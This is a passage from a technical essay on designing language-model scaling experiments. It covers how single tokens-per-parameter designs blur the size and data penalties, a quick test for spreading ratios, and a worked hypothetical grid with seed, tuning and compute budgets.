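| b = 0 | Horizontal | Parameter count |
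| a = b | Slope of −1 | Total unique tokens |
| a = 2b | Slope of −1/2 | Computation, for one epoch |

For latent feedback, the lines that Huang and colleagues drew ran almost vertically.

The formula also shows why two careful teams can disagree about what size does. Since U is N times U/N, it can be rewritten as

effect = c + (a − b) × log N + b × log U

If a is 0 and b is 0.02, size makes no difference at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, but at a fixed number of tokens the effect shrinks by 0.02 for every tenfold increase in size. Claims about size therefore need to specify which quantity was held fixed.

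### Runs at a single ratio

Scaling laws have the same problem. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, proved that runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters barely separate the size penalty from the data penalty. If every run has D = kN, the basic law becomes

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(k^β × N^β)

and when the two exponents are equal, it reduces to

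loss = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The runs determine only the sum in brackets. Suppose k is 20 and both exponents are 1/3. A law with A = 5 and B = 13.57 and another with A = 8 and B = 5.43 both give a sum of 10. They predict the same loss for every model trained at 20 tokens per parameter, so more runs at that ratio cannot show which law is right. At 320 tokens per parameter, the second law predicts 26% more removable loss than the first. The compute-optimal ratio is 20 under the first law and 0.31 under the second.

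Fitted exponents usually differ a little. Hoffmann and colleagues reported about 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. The two penalties then shrink at slightly different rates, so the runs can separate A from B, but only weakly. The *condition number* measures how unevenly the runs determine different combinations of A and B. At a condition number of 100, the least certain combination has ten times the uncertainty of the most certain one.

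Kricheli and colleagues showed that this number grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents, so halving the gap quadruples it. With the exponents from Hoffmann and colleagues and 14 model sizes at one ratio, the number is between 1,000 and 10,000. The problem affects four common forms of scaling law, though it is mildest for the form used by Kaplan and colleagues. Adding a term for the interaction between N and D makes it worse. A team that has runs at only one ratio can still fit the reduced law and report the combined coefficient, but it cannot tell how much of the loss comes from size and how much from data.

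### The spread of ratios

Training at several ratios fixes this if they are far enough apart. Kricheli and colleagues derived a test that needs only the planned ratios, an estimate of β and a target for the condition number. It assumes that every size trains at every ratio. The design passes if V is at least τ, where

V = mean of k^(−2β) − (mean of k^(−β))²

τ = (1 + mean of k^(−2β))²/target

V is the variance of k^(−β) across the ratios, so it is zero for a single ratio, and such a design always fails. For ratios of 20 and 200, with β = 0.28 and a target of 100,

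20^(−0.28) = 0.432 and 200^(−0.28) = 0.227

V = [(0.432 − 0.227)/2]² = 0.0105

τ = [1 + (0.432² + 0.227²)/2]²/100 = 0.0125

V is 84% of τ, so this design narrowly fails. For ratios of 5 and 500, V is 0.0533 and τ is 0.0148, so the design passes easily.

The test is approximate because it ignores the gap between the exponents. The exact condition number also depends on the model sizes. Kricheli and colleagues give it for three of the pairs below, using their ten training sizes, and the same calculation gives the other two.

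| Ratios | V/τ | Result of the quick test | Exact condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 1.13 | Pass | 148 |
| 20 and 100 | 0.48 | Fail | 80 |
| 20 and 200 | 0.84 | Fail | about 42 |
| 20 and 400 | 1.22 | Pass | 27 |
| 5 and 500 | 3.6 | Pass | about 15 |

The combination of 20 and 200 meets the target according to the exact figures, but the combination of 1 and 5 does not. Kricheli and colleagues recommend the quick test for screening and the exact calculation for the decision, which a team can make before training anything.

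The threshold also depends on the units for counting tokens, because changing them rescales B. Ratios of 20 and 2,000 determine the two penalties exactly as well as 5 and 500 do, although V/τ falls from 3.6 to 2.0. The information comes from the spread between the lowest and highest ratios. Adding a middle ratio usually lowers V, but it makes it possible to check whether the law has the right shape between those two.

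### Evidence for varied ratios

Kricheli and colleagues tested the idea on about 1,900 transformers with 5 to 77 million parameters, including embeddings. In the narrow design, they trained ten model sizes at 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. In the varied design, they trained the same ten sizes on 12 fixed amounts of text, from about 10 million to 276 million tokens, so the ratios ran from roughly 0.2 to 55. They fitted four forms of scaling law to the results of each design, on five text collections, and compared the laws' predictions for larger models and longer runs.

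The varied design predicted better than the narrow design in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, with an average error of 0.156 against 0.237. The narrow design fitted its own training runs more closely, so closeness of fit did not show which design would predict better.

The 97.3% overstates the certainty of this result because the 1,500 comparisons all use the same set of trained models. They cover 50 combinations of text, law and epoch, each repeated with 30 random starting points for the curve fitting. A fairer summary is that the varied design had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations. This finding is also experimental and not covered by the theorem, which compares a varied design with a single ratio, whereas the narrow design here had 12 ratios.

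Other tests by the same team gave weaker results. In a preliminary experiment with ratios of 10 to 15, the varied design won only 19 of 30 comparisons, a result compatible with chance. When the numbers of runs were equal and the designs failed the threshold, it won 68.5% of comparisons for the basic scaling law. In public data from ten sets of models trained by others, varied subsets won only half of the comparisons with narrow subsets of the same size. Varied subsets did better when they met the threshold and the narrow ones did not, but only at targets much looser than 100.

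Better predictions did not guarantee sensible coefficients. On Wikipedia text, the narrow design implied that the best N grows as C^0.36 and the varied design implied C^0.68, while the accepted exponent is about 0.5. All the models used the same training recipe, and Lourie and colleagues found that models this small need extensive tuning before they follow a clear scaling law.

#### Published designs that fail

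The team also applied its quick test to published work. Of 206 candidate papers, 24 fitted a law in both N and D and gave enough detail to recover the ratios. At a target of 100, 11 designs passed and 13 failed, three of them because they used a single ratio. Those that passed include the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues, and Gadre and colleagues. The study of German and English mixtures by Sedova and colleagues failed because all its runs had 100 tokens per parameter, but its conclusions are about the mixture and do not rely on the split between size and data.

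Most failures are mild. Nine of the ten failing designs with several ratios have condition numbers between 120 and 380, and the team calls the split in such cases weakly determined but does not call the fit unusable. Bhagia and colleagues used a failing design, with four ratios from 20 to 200, but still predicted the task loss of much larger models to within about 7%.

Passing the test does not show that the coefficients are right. The runs from Hoffmann and colleagues pass comfortably, yet a later refit of them moved the data exponent from 0.285 to 0.366. The proof behind the test requires training every model size at every ratio. Only 6 of the 24 designs met this condition, and all six failed, so the test is a rule of thumb for the 11 that passed.

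### A design for an invented finding

Suppose a team tests a new attention method by training models of 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens each. The method lowers the loss by 0.040, 0.020 and 0.000 respectively, and the team concludes that it works only in small models.

The ladder supports at least two other conclusions, because tokens per parameter fall from 500 to 5 while computation rises a hundredfold. Crossing three model sizes with three widely spaced values of tokens per parameter can distinguish between these conclusions. Each entry below gives the training tokens for one run and its computation, calculated as 6ND.

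| N | 5 tokens per parameter | 50 tokens per parameter | 500 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 50 million; 3 × 10^15 | 500 million; 3 × 10^16 | 5 billion; 3 × 10^17 |
| 32 million | 160 million; 3 × 10^16 | 1.6 billion; 3 × 10^17 | 16 billion; 3 × 10^18 |
| 100 million | 500 million; 3 × 10^17 | 5 billion; 3 × 10^18 | 50 billion; 3 × 10^19 |

One run in each cell takes 3.7 × 10^19 operations in total, and the bottom right cell uses 81% of them. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on only 20 tokens per parameter, would take more than three times as many operations as all nine runs combined. At the same ratio, one run with 1.07 billion parameters takes as many operations as 64 runs with 134 million.

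N includes the output embedding table but not the input table. A vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens keeps the output table from dominating the smallest model's parameter count. All three models have 12 layers, with widths of 240, 448 and 800, so size varies at fixed depth.

#### Repeated text and depth

The grid uses each token once, so three more runs, one per model size, test repetition. Each trains for ten epochs on 5 unique tokens per parameter, or 50 training tokens per parameter in total. Comparing each run with the same-size cell at 5 tokens per parameter shows the effect of repeating the text, and comparing it with the cell at 50 shows the effect of replacing repeated text with fresh text at equal training length.

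The data pools should be nested, so that each smaller pool is the start of the larger ones. Huang and colleagues removed duplicates, then ordered their documents so that every such starting portion had the same mixture of sources. Otherwise, a small pool might differ from a large one in content as well as amount, and hidden duplicates would add uncounted repeats.

One extra model, with 6 layers and a width of 632, tests the effect of depth. Its layers contain 28.8 million weights, almost the same as the 28.9 million in the 12-layer model with a width of 448. Both models have ordinary proportions. Training the extra model on 50 tokens per parameter takes 3 × 10^17 operations.

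#### Patterns and explanations

Three explanations fit the original ladder exactly but predict different results in the corners of the grid. The numbers are the reduction in loss.

| Explanation | 10M, ratio 5 | 10M, ratio 500 | 100M, ratio 5 | 100M, ratio 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gain shrinks with parameter count | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| The gain grows with tokens per parameter | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.040 |
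| The gain shrinks with computation | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.000 |

The second row would reverse the team's conclusion. It would mean that the method did not help the 1-billion-parameter model only because that model was trained on 5 tokens per parameter, and that it might help a large model trained for as long as released models are.

If the second row is right, the gain is 0.000 at 5 fresh tokens per parameter and 0.020 at 50. After ten epochs on the small pool, a gain of 0.020 would mean that training length matters and fresh text does not, while a gain of 0.000 would mean the opposite. By the formula of Huang and colleagues, ten epochs at this ratio are equivalent to about 4.4 epochs of fresh text, which would give a gain of about 0.013, though this extrapolates beyond the range they tested.

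The depth pair needs a similar comparison. If the gain is 0.030 with 6 layers and 0.020 with 12, at equal N and D, then depth itself affects the gain. Part of the decline in the original ladder might then come from the extra layers of its larger models.

Results will rarely match one row exactly. Fitting the formula for lines of equal effect to the nine cells gives a and b with error bars. If the causes are mixed, both values will differ from zero.

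#### Seeds

Random variation between runs sets the number of repeats. If s is the standard deviation of the loss between runs that differ only in their random seed, and Δ is the difference to detect, a standard rule of thumb for the number of runs of each method is

n ≈ 16 × (s/Δ)²

With s = 0.01 and Δ = 0.02, n = 4 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

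Published estimates of this variation differ widely. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) reports that loss changes by up to 4% between random initialisations. On a loss of 2.5 that is 0.1, and if 0.1 were the standard deviation, the rule would require 400 runs. The gap between the two designs that Huang and colleagues compared varied by less than 0.002, and with variation that small, one run would be enough. A team therefore has to measure the variation in its own set-up, and three seeds per cell give a rough first estimate.

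Late checkpoints from one run can substitute for extra seeds and take less compute. Across the tests that Heineman and colleagues studied, the variation in scores between late checkpoints explained 82% of the differences in how much scores changed with the initial weights, and 86% of the differences in how much they changed with the order of the data. They also compared 25 training mixtures and found that some tests were much better than others at preserving the ranking of mixtures from small models to a 1-billion-parameter model. Tests tended to preserve the ranking better when the spread between models was large relative to the fluctuation between checkpoints (a correlation of 0.79). A team that evaluates its method by test scores should check this ratio before choosing the tests.

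#### Tuning

Tuning hyperparameters takes more runs than repeating an experiment with different seeds. Based on figures from Lourie and colleagues, random search needs 37 tries at 4 million parameters, and 10 at 134 million, for a 95% chance of coming within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. That tolerance is very loose, because at four characters per token it equals about 0.28 in loss, 14 times the gain the team is trying to explain.

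A more directed search makes better use of the budget. Huang and colleagues started from predicted values, widened the search range whenever the best setting lay at its edge, then fitted a smooth curve to the results and took its lowest point. The hypothetical team could try 64 settings for each method at 10 million parameters, 32 at 32 million and 16 at 100 million, but only 4 in the cell that needs the most compute. Both methods need the same tuning effort, and so do the repeated-text runs, because their best weight decay will differ.

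| Part of the design, both methods | Runs | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nine cells with tuning | 648 | 6.0 × 10^20 |
| Ten epochs on the small pools, with tuning | 224 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| The 6-layer model, with tuning | 64 | 0.2 × 10^20 |
| Two extra seeds for all 13 combinations | 52 | 1.6 × 10^20 |
| Total | 988 | 9.0 × 10^20 |

The total equals about 7.5 runs of a 1-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter. Gadre and colleagues used about 100 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s for 2.4 × 10^19 operations. At that rate, the total would take about 3,800 chip-hours, or 20 days on eight chips. They fit their own scaling law with only five runs, but they had first trained 435 models to find good settings, so the compute used for the final runs is a poor guide to the compute a whole study needs.

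Intermediate checkpoints can add measurements without extra training. Choshen and colleagues fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 published models and found that using checkpoints greatly improved the fits. For the same total computation, many small, partly trained models often gave better predictions than a few large ones, because one anomalous run can distort a fit to a small set of models. Checkpoints from the same run share its seed and settings, so they don't replace runs with other seeds.

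### What the design misses

The depth test uses one model size and one ratio of data to parameters, so it would miss a method that needs more layers only when text is plentiful. Doubling the number of layers also gives little evidence about 64-layer models. The repetition test has only one level, and ten epochs may be harmless for one method but cause overfitting with another.

The design also does not separate the number of weight updates from the number of training tokens. If the best batch size grows with the number of tokens, a method that depends on updates will look much like one that depends on tokens. Two runs on the same text with different batch sizes would separate them. All the runs also use the same mixture of text, and a different mixture can change the relation between loss and ability.

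Testing three values of each quantity can reveal a gradual bend in its effect, but not a narrow threshold between two of those values. For example, an ability that appears suddenly at 200 tokens per parameter would show up only as a difference between the cells at 50 and 500.

### The remaining distance to large models

The grid covers a tenfold range of model sizes, and Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion parameters, is 320 times the size of the grid's largest model. Training it on 36 trillion tokens took about 6.9 × 10^24 operations by the formula 6ND, roughly 7,700 times as many as the whole design requires.

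Small errors in the size effect grow over the extrapolation from 100 million to 32 billion parameters, which is 2.5 factors of ten. With three seeds and the low variation that Huang and colleagues saw, the standard error of the size coefficient a would be about 0.001 for each tenfold increase in size. A size effect too small to notice in the grid could therefore change the gain by 0.005, a quarter of the 0.020 seen at 50 tokens per parameter. This assumes that the trend stays straight, which can't be checked with the grid.

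Predicting a larger model's result before training it is a better test than fitting all the runs at once. Huang and colleagues fitted their law to models of up to 271 million parameters, then predicted the losses of a 778-million-parameter model to within 0.3%. For the invented finding, training a 1-billion-parameter model at 5 tokens per parameter would not distinguish the three explanations, since all of them predict no gain. At 50 tokens per parameter, the ratio explanation predicts a gain of 0.020 and the size explanation predicts none, but one run of each method would take 6 × 10^20 operations, two-thirds of the compute budget. The same test with 300 million parameters takes 5.4 × 10^19 operations, and the ratio explanation predicts a gain of 0.020 while the size explanation predicts about 0.011.

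In their survey, Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far such predictions can reach. Only 13 of 51 papers trained models with more than 2 billion parameters, and most of those that reported a count used fewer than 50 data points for each law. Choshen and colleagues predicted the loss of the 175-billion-parameter OPT model from smaller ones, borrowing the size term from another model family. The error was 37% with models up to 8.7 billion parameters and still 15% with models up to 30 billion.

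Small experiments can match the tokens per parameter of large models much more easily than their size. The highest ratio in the grid, 500, is above the median of 210 for released dense models with 10 to 100 billion parameters. If the lines of equal effect are vertical, the small models already cover the typical ratio for those larger models, and the remaining question is whether the lines stay vertical as size increases.
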